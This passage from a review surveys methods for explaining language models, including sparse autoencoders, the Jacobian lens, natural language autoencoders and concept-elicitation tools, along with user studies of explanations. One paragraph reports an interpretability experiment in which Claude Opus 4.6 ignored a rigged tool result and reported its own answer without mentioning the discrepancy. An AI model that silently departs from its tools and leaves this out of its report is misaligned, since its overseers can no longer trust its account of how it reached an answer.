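In 2025, several research groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports that Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are classifiers like the one TCAV trains to recognise a concept. Wu and colleagues criticised the use of sparse autoencoder features to control a model's output, in a paper whose title includes "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

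Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt the same year when they found that sparse autoencoders could produce interpretable features even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. This is possible because the activations of a random network still depend on the input text. If the same word always produces similar activations, a feature can respond to that word and get a sensible label. A good label therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the concept, let alone used it for a prediction. Another paper, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), is titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If so, retraining the autoencoder might change an explanation even though the model hasn't changed.

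These problems are serious, but the comparison with probes used a task that suits probes. If a developer already suspects that a sentiment model relies on complaints about service, and has labelled examples, a probe is the obvious choice. But a probe can't reveal that the model relies on a director's name if nobody has thought to look for it. Sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding possibilities like this, which can then be checked with other tests.

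In one such case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The researchers then traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the output. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the tool, and that it had more influence than a feature for the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer while reading the question. Tracing of this kind comes closer to explaining a decision than a list of labelled features does, because it shows which features influenced the answer.

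However, most work on descriptions concerns individual features. Describing the way many features combine to produce an output is harder, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* calls doing this automatically an open challenge.

### Reading activations as words

Two methods from 2026 avoid the separate labelling step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced one of them, the Jacobian lens. A language model already turns activations into words in its last step, which converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token. The lens estimates what an earlier layer's activations would contribute to those scores.

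To build it, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the earlier activations changes the final ones, at the same position and at later positions in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects what the activations generally make the model likely to write, not their role in one particular sentence. The average is a table of numbers, J, and the lens calculates

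scores = softmax(W · norm(J · a))

where a stands for the earlier activations, norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for converting activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The explanation is a list of the highest-scoring tokens.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". None of this appeared in the text the model wrote, and a method that scores the input words couldn't have shown the intermediate result.

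Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these activations affected the output. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the direction for its choice, say "soccer", with the direction for another item, say "rugby". In 88% of trials, the new item was then among the model's five most likely outputs. They repeated the test with concept representations obtained without the lens. They split each representation into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

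This is stronger evidence than a correlation between labels and activations, but it concerns only what a model can report. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage that required an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. The model can therefore use a property that the lens doesn't show. If it classifies reviews in a similarly automatic way, its reasons could be missing from the lens too. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks the lens will cover.

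The lens also produces only single tokens. A reader has to recognise that "prompt" and "injection" belong together, and a list containing "waiter", "rude" and "friend" doesn't show who was rude to whom. Some lists make no sense, and the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, but the lens takes little compute to use once someone has built it. The main experiments used Anthropic's models, but *J-Space*, an introduction to the method on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example with an open model.

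### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, the subject of the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, produce whole sentences. One language model turns a set of activations into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for reducing the reconstruction error. The idea is that a description has to contain information about the activations if the second model is to rebuild them. The share of the variance it recovers is

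1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

which is 0 if it always guesses the average activations and 1 if it rebuilds them perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both models with summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a value of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They mentioned the language long before the model used it, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Word scores might have highlighted "vodka" in one of the prompts, but the model still answered in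 Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne".

However, the training rewards only reconstruction, so a description can include false claims. For example, one description of a text about Korean history named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical follow-up on the Alignment Forum, reports that in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' data, 64% of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details.

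The follow-up trained similar autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the standard version, the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training, while reconstruction improved. The researchers also trained a version that started with deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still false, but it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the standard version.

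One possible reason is that nearly all the descriptions, including the false ones, quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the paragraph about the last word recovered 67%, so the other paragraphs apparently added little. The result also fits the idea that false claims can carry information if they are false in a consistent way. For example, if descriptions always said "dogs" for texts about baking, the second model could learn that "dogs" meant baking, but a person would be misled.

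This is a strong objection to using reconstruction as evidence that a description is true, but it applies less strongly to the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6, since Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model and the follow-up used only 20,000 documents. Training also removed some irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every initial description, the sentence disappeared after about an eighth of the final training stage.

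Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by changing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time. A description that passes such a test deserves more trust, but each test takes extra work that few readers could do.

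### Developers gain more than users

Given this research, it is hard to argue that text methods are simply less developed than image methods. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders on image models too, and the Jacobian lens gives direct access to words because the models produce text. For developers, the gap has narrowed considerably. They can search a model for concepts nobody listed, form a hypothesis from a readable description and test it by changing activations. They can also accept a tool that is often wrong, as long as it leads them to something they can check, such as a batch of faulty training examples.

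The benefits for other people are smaller. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* notes that this field has traditionally focused on debugging by experts and tests its results on people less often than related fields do. Nearly all the research also concerns English. To explain why it rejected a particular review, a platform would have to identify, check and summarise the features that mattered. People outside the company usually can't do this because they lack access to the activations.

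Outsiders can ask for an explanation in words. If the platform used a language model to make the decision, that model can explain its own answer, though the explanation may be inaccurate. But if the filter is a separate classifier, a chatbot that explains the rejection can only guess from the review how the classifier reached its decision.

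## Asking people for the concepts

Many methods that find concepts in text models leave a person to work out afterwards what the concepts mean. Concept elicitation involves people earlier. In its full form, it is a loop in which software proposes a group of texts or image regions that seem to belong together and shows a person some examples. The person names the group, merges it with another, splits it or rejects it. The software then retrains, or rescores its data, using the new concept, and someone checks whether the concept picks out the right examples.

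Bodria and colleagues pointed to two works on learning from people's explanations of text. Neither covers the whole loop, and only one collects anything like concepts.

### Describing emails to a computer

Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017), in *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, taught a computer to recognise kinds of email from sentences people wrote about them. They use "concept" for the whole category, such as meeting requests. In the rest of this literature, the word means something closer to the properties people mention, such as a date in the subject line.

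They paid 146 crowdworkers to write emails in seven categories. In a separate task, workers saw a small inbox where half the emails belonged to one category and were marked with a star. The workers wrote up to five statements about that category. One wrote, "Some reminders will have a date and time in the subject". The two tasks produced 1,030 emails and 235 statements.

The software turns each statement into a test that it can run on any email. An email x then becomes a list z with a one or a zero for each statement, and a simple classifier predicts the category y from z. Turning statements into tests is the hard part, because the software isn't given the correct reading of each statement. For example, it might turn the statement about reminders into a test for whether the subject line contains the word "date".

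Srivastava and colleagues assume that a correct reading is more likely to separate the category from other emails. Suppose four out of five reminders have an actual date in the subject line and no other email does, while the word "date" appears in none of them. Only the first reading helps with the classification, so the training favours it. Formally, the method looks for a classifier and a translator that together make

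log p(y | z) + log p(z | x, statements)

as large as possible, averaged over the likely values of z. It alternates between estimating z and updating the classifier and the translator.

The table shows F1 scores with only ten labelled emails. "Policy" covers announcements of office rules, and "employee" covers requests from a boss.

| What the classifier used | Average of seven categories | Policy | Employee |
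|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs in the emails | 0.487 | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| Only the statements about specific keywords | 0.522 | 0.748 | 0.429 |
| All statements, translated by the software | 0.598 | 0.898 | 0.351 |
| All statements, translated by hand | 0.641 | 0.917 | 0.397 |

Srivastava and colleagues report a 30% improvement over other methods. That is about right compared with a classifier that only counts single words, which scored 0.455, but the improvement is 23% over word pairs and 15% over the keyword statements. The last comparison is the most demanding because that classifier also used what people had written.

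The statements helped less with requests from a boss. The classifier did worse with the software's translations than with word pairs, and correct translations raised the score only from 0.385 to 0.397. It scored higher, at 0.429, with the keyword statements alone. Perhaps people found it hard to say what sets such emails apart, or ten examples were too few to show which statements mattered.

The software could not handle about a quarter of the statements. For example, it had no test for "These emails are from weird addresses", so it treated the statement as false for every email. It also ignored words such as "usually" and "always". *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018) later used the difference between such words to train classifiers without labelled examples. These did about as well as classifiers trained on a small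 number of labels.

A classifier of this kind could explain its decisions in people's own sentences, though the 2017 experiments measured only classification and the accuracy of the translations. Only 30% of the software's translations exactly matched the ones made by hand. Classification suffered little, partly because statements overlap and partly because a wrong translation often gives the same answers as the right one. But a reader who saw the original sentence would assume that the classifier had applied it as written. Showing the reader the test that the software ran would be safer.

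### Reasons that fit only one question

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected workers' written reasons for the answers to multiple-choice questions. One question was why people couldn't understand a man who had got drunk, and the right answer was "slurred speech". The worker explained that drunk people have difficulty speaking.

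Workers saw the question, the choices and the right answer. They highlighted the words in the question that supported the answer and wrote a short reason. The software rejected reasons of fewer than four words, and the researchers had formulaic ones rewritten. The original version of the dataset covers 8,560 questions with three choices each, and a later one covers 10,962 with five. Only one person explained each question, so the dataset can't show whether different people would have given the same reasons.

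Rajani and colleagues then trained GPT, an early language model, to write similar reasons from the question and the choices, without the correct answer. BERT received these reasons along with the question and picked an answer. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on development questions for the three-choice version and on test questions for the five-choice version.

| Reasons given to BERT | Three choices | Five choices |
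|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Written by people, during training only | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| Written by GPT, during training and testing | 72.6 | 55.7 |
| Written by people, during training and testing | 89.8 | not reported |

Rajani and colleagues point out that the 89.8% is not a fair result, because the people who wrote the reasons knew the answer. In the three-choice version, 58% of the reasons contain the answer. GPT's reasons helped a great deal with three choices but not with five. In many of the five-choice questions that BERT got wrong, GPT's reason contained the right answer, so a reader would have seen a sensible reason next to an answer that didn't follow from it.

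A false reason could also be useful. For a question about how knitting makes people feel, GPT wrote that knitting is the only relaxing thing. This is false, but it points to the right answer, "relaxation".

These sentences are justifications rather than concepts. The reason about drunk people's speech fits only one question, so nobody can score other questions for it or measure how much it matters to a model in general. The workers were also defending the right answer, not explaining how a model reached its own. Someone could try to derive concepts by grouping the sentences under names such as "what an object is for", but that would be a separate project from that of Rajani and colleagues, who mainly wanted more accurate answers.

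### Choosing patches of a picture

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) already described a complete human-in-the-loop system for images. The system, ConceptExtract, is for developers who want to find out why an image model makes mistakes. It cuts pictures into patches and arranges them on the screen so that patches with similar activations are close together. It can also mark the patches on which the model was wrong.

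In one example, a user notices that many of the patches with errors show orange and black stripes. She picks four or five patches with stripes and as many without, and the software trains a small network to recognise stripes from the model's activations. This takes about 50 seconds. The network then gives every patch a score between 0 and 1. The user looks for patches with confident but wrong scores, labels some of them and trains the network again. When the high-scoring patches nearly all show stripes, she saves the concept under a name. The system then calculates the concept's TCAV score and shows how often the model is wrong on pictures with stripes.

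Zhao and colleagues tested the loop on a model that detects objects lying on the road. In the standard setting, the user labels ten patches with the concept and ten without, then four of each in three further rounds, for a total of 44 labels. They compared this with ordinary active learning, in which the user labels the patches that the software classifies with the least confidence. The versions in which people chose the patches and marked the relevant area did better on both concepts, even a version that used only 16 labels.

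The concepts also helped improve the model. The user noticed that it sometimes missed objects in the shadow of a tree, created a "shadow" concept and found that the model did worse on pictures that contained it. After the model was trained further on pictures with artificial shadows, the overlap between the predicted and actual area of these objects rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and for a different model it rose from 57.4% to 58.6%. Zhao and colleagues report feedback from only one industry expert, who saw the system in a video call, and they acknowledge that the system still needs a full evaluation in practice.

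The same loop would be slower with text. A developer can see dozens of patches on one screen and reject the wrong ones at a glance. Labelling 44 reviews of 200 words means reading 8,800 words, which takes about 35 minutes at 250 words a minute, plus the time spent finding the most useful reviews to label. A patch with stripes also shows little else, whereas a review that mentions a rude waiter usually mentions the food too. Labelling the whole review as an example of rude service therefore gives the software less precise information.

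### Editing concepts that a language model proposes

A language model can do much of this reading. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLooM, which proposes concepts from a collection of texts and lets an analyst change them. Conventional topic models group texts with similar words and return lists of words, such as "women, power, female" for one collection of social media posts. For the same posts, LLooM returned "Criticism of traditional gender roles", defined by the question "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?"

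LLooM gets from the texts to such a question in four steps:

1. A language model picks out quotations from each text and condenses them into two to four bullet points of five to eight words.
2. The software separates the bullet points from their texts and groups those with similar meanings.
3. A language model looks for patterns within each group. For each pattern it writes a short name and a question that defines it, and selects one or two typical examples.
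4. A language model answers the question for every text on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which the software converts into a score.

LLooM can then repeat the process on texts that fit no concept, or that fit only concepts so general that they apply to at least half the collection.

For restaurant reviews, the process might summarize the review about the waiter who rolled his eyes as "waiter was dismissive of a customer", group that bullet point with "staff ignored our questions", and propose the concept "poor service". An analyst who finds this too broad can split it, perhaps into rude service and slow service. She can also merge concepts, reword the question that defines a concept, or write a new one. LLooM rescores the texts after each change.

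In four trial analyses, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic, a widely used topic model. Lam and colleagues also measured what share of the topics in human-made lists each method recovered. On summaries of bills from the US Congress, LLooM recovered 74%, GPT-4 Turbo 56% when asked directly, and BERTopic 29%. On Wikipedia articles, LLooM did no better than GPT-4, possibly because GPT-4's training data included the articles and their topics. On artificial texts about politics, LLooM and GPT-4 Turbo both recovered 98% of broad topics such as healthcare. LLooM recovered 71% of narrower topics such as health insurance, compared with 55% for GPT-4 Turbo.

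Two researchers also used LLooM in one-hour sessions on data they had already published about. One of them, who studied hostility between political parties, rated 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts as helpful, compared with five of BERTopic's eight topics. LLooM's concept "Political Party Positions" led the researcher to a previously unnoticed pattern of attacks on the other party's positions. The researcher also narrowed a general concept about policy to "Crisis", with the question "Does this example mention crisis due to a policy?" Many of the matching posts were hostile. This illustrates the loop well, but two experts are too few to show how well it works in general.

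LLooM can introduce errors at each step. An eight-word bullet point can easily leave out a negation, and LLooM doesn't check that the quotations are exact or that the bullet points are accurate. Its results also vary between runs. In a comparison with human labels, 70% of the texts that LLooM assigned to a concept belonged there, so an analyst should expect about three in ten not to fit.

The main obstacle in the 2017 work was translating people's sentences into formal tests. LLooM's defining questions avoid this step because a language model can directly answer whether, for example, an email comes from a weird address. Unlike a formal test, however, the model's interpretation of "weird" can't be inspected.

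### Criteria from experts

Researchers can also use people's concepts to judge an explanation rather than to build one. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) does this for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. Two of the tasks, rating the politeness of a conversation and labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment, use text as input. The others use images or measurements over time.

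An OpenAI research tool first searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined the lists. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to get worse quickly. Once the lists are finished, experts don't have to read the individual explanations.

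To score an explanation, a language model splits it into separate claims and removes repetitions. Claims with no basis in the input get zero, as do claims that don't help to explain the prediction. The language model groups the remaining claims by criterion and decides whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim that belongs to several groups gets the highest of their scores, so the total for n claims is

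score = (1/n) · Σ_i max_k (match between criterion k and the group that contains claim i)

Suppose a model rates a message as polite and outputs four claims about it: the message contains an apology, it contains the word "please", it mentions a web page, and its writer is young. If the first two claims completely match the psychologists' criteria and the other two score zero, the overall score is 0.5.

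Across six commercial language models and four ways of prompting them, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on the two text tasks but only from 0.30 to 0.56 on sepsis. More elaborate prompts didn't consistently help. Models that predicted more accurately didn't generally give explanations closer to the experts' criteria.

That last result is a reason not to treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness. A model's explanation can mention the patient's age because medical texts often do, even when the prediction depends on something else. T-FIX measures plausibility to experts, which is a stricter standard than plausibility to crowdworkers but still doesn't establish faithfulness.

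### When people are unsure or disagree

People who label concepts also make mistakes, and they are sometimes unsure of their answers. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied this with the bird photographs that are popular in research on concept bottlenecks. In the original dataset, annotators could rate their confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A developer has to decide whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, and this choice sometimes had a large effect on a model's accuracy. The ratings also don't show what the annotator was unsure about. For example, someone may be certain that a beak isn't rounded but unable to decide between two pointed shapes.

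Collins and colleagues therefore built UElic, a platform on which people select every option they consider possible and drag a bar to show how likely each one is. Each of the 89 participants described two birds in terms of 28 properties, which gave 4,984 answers. Most participants judged their own certainty reasonably well, but a few judged it very badly. For example, someone who gives ten features a probability of 90% each when only seven are present is overconfident by 20 percentage points. On average, participants underestimated the probability of unlikely options and overestimated that of likely ones. They often chose exactly 0 or 100, possibly to save effort.

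People's uncertainty matters when they correct a model's concept scores. Bottlenecks trained on definite labels benefited much less from corrections when the person was unsure, and some uncertain corrections turned a right prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels helped, unless the labels were too uncertain. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) trained a bottleneck to choose which concept to ask a person about next, but they treated every answer as correct.

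These experiments used images, and text may be worse in some respects. A bird's tail can be hidden behind a branch, but everyone agrees that the bird has one. If a diner calls the service "interesting", one reader may see sarcasm and another mild praise, and there may be no fact that settles who is right. In the study of LLooM, agreement between people who judged whether texts fitted a concept was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. That is well above chance, even though the concepts were subjective, but the remaining disagreement limits how accurate any concept score can be.

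Havaldar and colleagues suggest keeping separate lists of criteria when experts disagree, so that each expert can judge explanations against their own list. This would suit doctors who want to check a model's reasoning. It would work less well for someone whose post a filter has removed, because the explanation would depend on whose list the platform had chosen.

Consulting experts also takes a lot of time. Havaldar and colleagues cite a study that took four weeks to interview 11 astronomers, and another in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. Asking for probabilities takes longer than asking for simple labels, according to Collins and colleagues.

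### Concepts that the model does not use

A person can also name a clear concept that the model does not use. Zhao and colleagues' road model had learned only to separate lost objects, road and background. When they trained small networks to find "dogs" and "bobby cars" (toy cars) in its activations, at most about half of the 50 highest-scoring patches were correct. With activations from a general image classifier, about 90% were correct for dogs and 70% for toy cars. The road model had apparently not needed to distinguish these concepts.

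A ConceptExtract user would notice this because the network would keep returning the wrong patches. A LLooM user would see no such sign, because LLooM describes a collection of texts, and its concepts come from a different language model than the one a developer may want to explain. If LLooM finds complaints about noise in many of the reviews a classifier rejected, other features of those reviews may still have caused the rejections, so a developer would have to test the classifier on edited reviews.

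A concept that is easy to find in a model's activations may still not affect the output, so finding it is only a first check. But a concept that fails this check is probably a poor choice for explaining that model, however natural it seems to the person who suggested it.

### Language models in place of people

Language models already do part of the work that people used to do in these systems. An average run of LLooM took 13.7 minutes and cost $1.44, nearly 80% of which went on scoring the texts. Lam and colleagues' trial analyses used at most 200 texts and 20 concepts, so scoring required up to 4,000 judgments. Paying people to make those judgments would cost far more, and they would have to start again whenever the analyst changed a concept.

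LLooM's judgments are also good enough for many purposes. They agreed with those of human annotators at 0.63 to 0.65, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But the model and human annotators still aren't interchangeable. If five people label a review, their individual mistakes partly cancel out, and a three-to-two split shows that the review is ambiguous. Asking the same language model five times mostly repeats the same mistake, especially with the settings Lam and colleagues used to keep its answers consistent.

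It is harder to tell whether language models can replace people in choosing the concepts. The experts for T-FIX left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, since politeness and sepsis have large literatures. But busy experts may also accept a list that looks reasonable without thinking of what is missing. Researchers could test this by asking some experts to write their own list before they see the draft, then comparing the two. Havaldar and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

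Some evidence suggests that people add things the software misses. During the sessions with LLooM, a researcher used their knowledge of the field to add a concept for social distrust (distrust of other people or society). Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment also supports this, since a language model's corrections helped much less than those of an equally accurate simulated expert.

Such gaps are harder to notice when language models also do the checks. In T-FIX, GPT-5-mini scored the explanations and was also one of the six models under test. The best and worst models stayed largely the same when two other language models did the scoring. This supports the ranking more than the scores themselves, since all three scorers may accept the same vague claims. Havaldar and colleagues had people check the scoring, but only for 35 explanations, and these annotators were doctoral students in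 machine learning whom the experts had trained.

A sensible approach is to have the language model draft concepts and score texts, while people decide which concepts to keep and check a sample of the scores. This should work well for restaurant reviews, because people have written a lot about what diners complain about. It will work less well for categories that only a few people know. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a professor sorting out emails from people looking for postdoctoral positions. A language model can predict that such emails include a CV, but only the professor can say which come from weird addresses.

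## Whether people can use the explanations

An explanation made of concepts that people chose themselves should be easy to read, but that doesn't make it useful. When a filter blocks a post and gives a moderator an explanation, the moderator might like it, use it to correctly predict the filter's next decision, or make better decisions about which posts to restore. Each outcome needs its own test, because people can like a false explanation, and someone who can predict every decision a filter makes may still not notice which ones are wrong. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers lack clear guidance on which aspects matter most.

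### The same test for reviews and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well people could predict a model's output for new inputs. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 responses about two neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

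In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers for those new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted the model's answer for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct label. The explanations never covered the inputs students had to predict, so they couldn't reveal the model's answers.

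Each student used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, a prototype method, a decision boundary method, or a combination of all four. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows small edits that lead to the opposite output. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Before seeing the explanations, students had an accuracy of about 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on the income data.

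| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income table produced a clear improvement. This fits the view that explanations help people less with models of text than with models of tables, but it is weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report no test of that difference, and their numbers don't establish it. If the groups are treated as independent, LIME's gain was 10.3 points larger on the table than on reviews, with a margin of error of about 13, so the true difference could be zero. Averaged over all five methods, the difference is 3.1 points with a margin of about 6.4, and two of the methods did better on reviews. With ten comparisons, there is also a 13%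 chance of at least one result as strong as LIME's even if no explanation had any effect.

The text task may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to the explanations. In the counterfactual test, software replaced words in the reviews. One altered review, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," changed the model's answer from positive to negative. LIME's explanation of the original review assigned weights below 0.04 to five words, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so it did not indicate that changing three of those words would matter. After seeing one of the explanations, students made only seven correct predictions out of 13. Hase and Bansal admit that no real review would use such words, but they still consider these inputs worth testing because the model has to respond to them.

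The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. LIME got the highest ratings for both kinds of data, 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for the table, although it improved predictions about reviews by only one point. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the table. Ratings may therefore be slightly informative, but a developer who chose the explanation method people rate highest could easily choose one that doesn't help.

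### How readers misread highlighted words

Readers can also misunderstand entirely faithful word scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with words coloured by importance. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one particular word had been to the model.

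The researchers chose the colours at random, so a word's length or meaning had no connection with its score. Any difference in ratings between long and short words of the same colour therefore had to come from the reader. Readers gave lower ratings to short words, and higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong positive or negative meanings. A long word has a larger coloured area, which may make it look more important. Readers may also assume that a model relies on the same words they would. Word length also affected ratings in a German fact-checking task and in a version of the experiment that used real scores from integrated gradients.

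*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed several of these effects with SHAP values and sentences from Wikipedia. Length, capital letters, a word's grammatical role and the number of sentences a person had already rated all affected the ratings.

These effects are statistically significant, but the samples were large, so the effects may be too small to matter in practice. Schuff and colleagues also measured how people interpreted the scores, not whether they could predict the model's output. But the bias against short words could still be a problem for short but important words such as "not".

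Bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours reduced the changes in people's ratings during the experiment. Importance scores for tables often appear as bar charts already, so explanations of tables may avoid the word-length effect. A bar chart would be easy to add for one sentence but hard to read for a 200-word review.

### Decisions about contracts

Understanding a model correctly doesn't guarantee better decisions. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which explanations affected prediction and decision-making differently. An explanation helps with decisions if people accept more of the model's correct answers and reject more of its wrong ones.

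Few text datasets are suitable for testing this. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 datasets for research on explanations of text and found 17 with a realistic task on which people might need help. Only four of these also involved more than a low risk of harm and had no quality problems. One unsuitable dataset contains laptop reviews that average 15 words, and people can easily tell whether such a short review is positive without a computer's help. The film reviews in Hase and Bansal's experiment are single sentences, so they would also be a poor choice for testing decisions, although they are fine for testing prediction.

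Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used non-disclosure agreements in their own experiments. Participants had to decide whether a contract supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The model had an F1 score of 89.8 overall but only 75.0 on contradictions, so it was good enough to be useful and still made mistakes a person could catch.

Participants could look at the model's answer and its confidence before making a first judgment, which they couldn't submit until 90 seconds had passed. They saw an explanation only after submitting that judgment, and then made a final decision. This design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. Including the model's confidence also makes the comparison stricter, because confidence is an easily obtained clue to whether an answer is right.

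Highlighting parts of the contract to explain the model's answers didn't improve people's decisions, and neither did showing training examples that had influenced the model. When people saw only the model's answers, they still couldn't work faster without doing worse.

One possible reason comes from a second experiment, in which the explanations pointed to the correct evidence even for claims that the model had probably got wrong. If a model finds the right clause in a contract but misinterprets it, highlighting the clause doesn't reveal the mistake and may even make the wrong answer look well supported. An explanation of how the model interpreted the clause might work better, provided it was faithful.

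The results cover one type of document and two forms of explanation, so they don't show that explanations of text never help with decisions. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list eight earlier studies whose designs and outcomes vary considerably.

### How many concepts a person can handle

Concepts should make it easier to see how a model interpreted the words, but a long list of concepts also has drawbacks. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured these drawbacks for images in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and the fourth got ten example pictures for each class. For each of ten pictures, participants had to identify which of four scenes the model had predicted.

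People in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see in each picture. The software added up the weights of those concepts and showed the resulting score for each of the four scenes.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct scene | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
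| Example pictures | | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of the concepts in the picture. Their accuracy hardly changed and was only slightly better than that of people given example pictures. The standard deviations for accuracy range from 22 to 30 points, so if the groups were about the same size, that advantage could easily be due to chance.

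The comparison is also less direct than it looks. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the scene that scored highest based on participants' ticks, instead of the participants' own guesses. Their result for these groups therefore measures how well people supply information to a formula, while the figure for example pictures measures what people could work out themselves.

Participants then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. A chart showed them how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, so they had to weigh simplicity against accuracy. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4.

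Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32 concepts, a reasonable rule of thumb that rests mainly on what participants said they preferred. The experiment doesn't show a threshold at 32, because nobody had to recognise more than 32 concepts and recognition was already worse with 16 than with eight.

Checking more concepts would probably take longer for text too, and people would probably miss more of them, but any specific number would be a guess. Most people can see a bed in a picture immediately, but they have to read a review to decide whether it is "dismissive", and they may disagree about the answer. This suggests a lower limit for text than for images. However, a text bottleneck scores the concepts itself, and a reader who only wants to know the reason for a decision can concentrate on the few with the largest effects, so a longer list might be manageable.

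### Two user studies of text concepts

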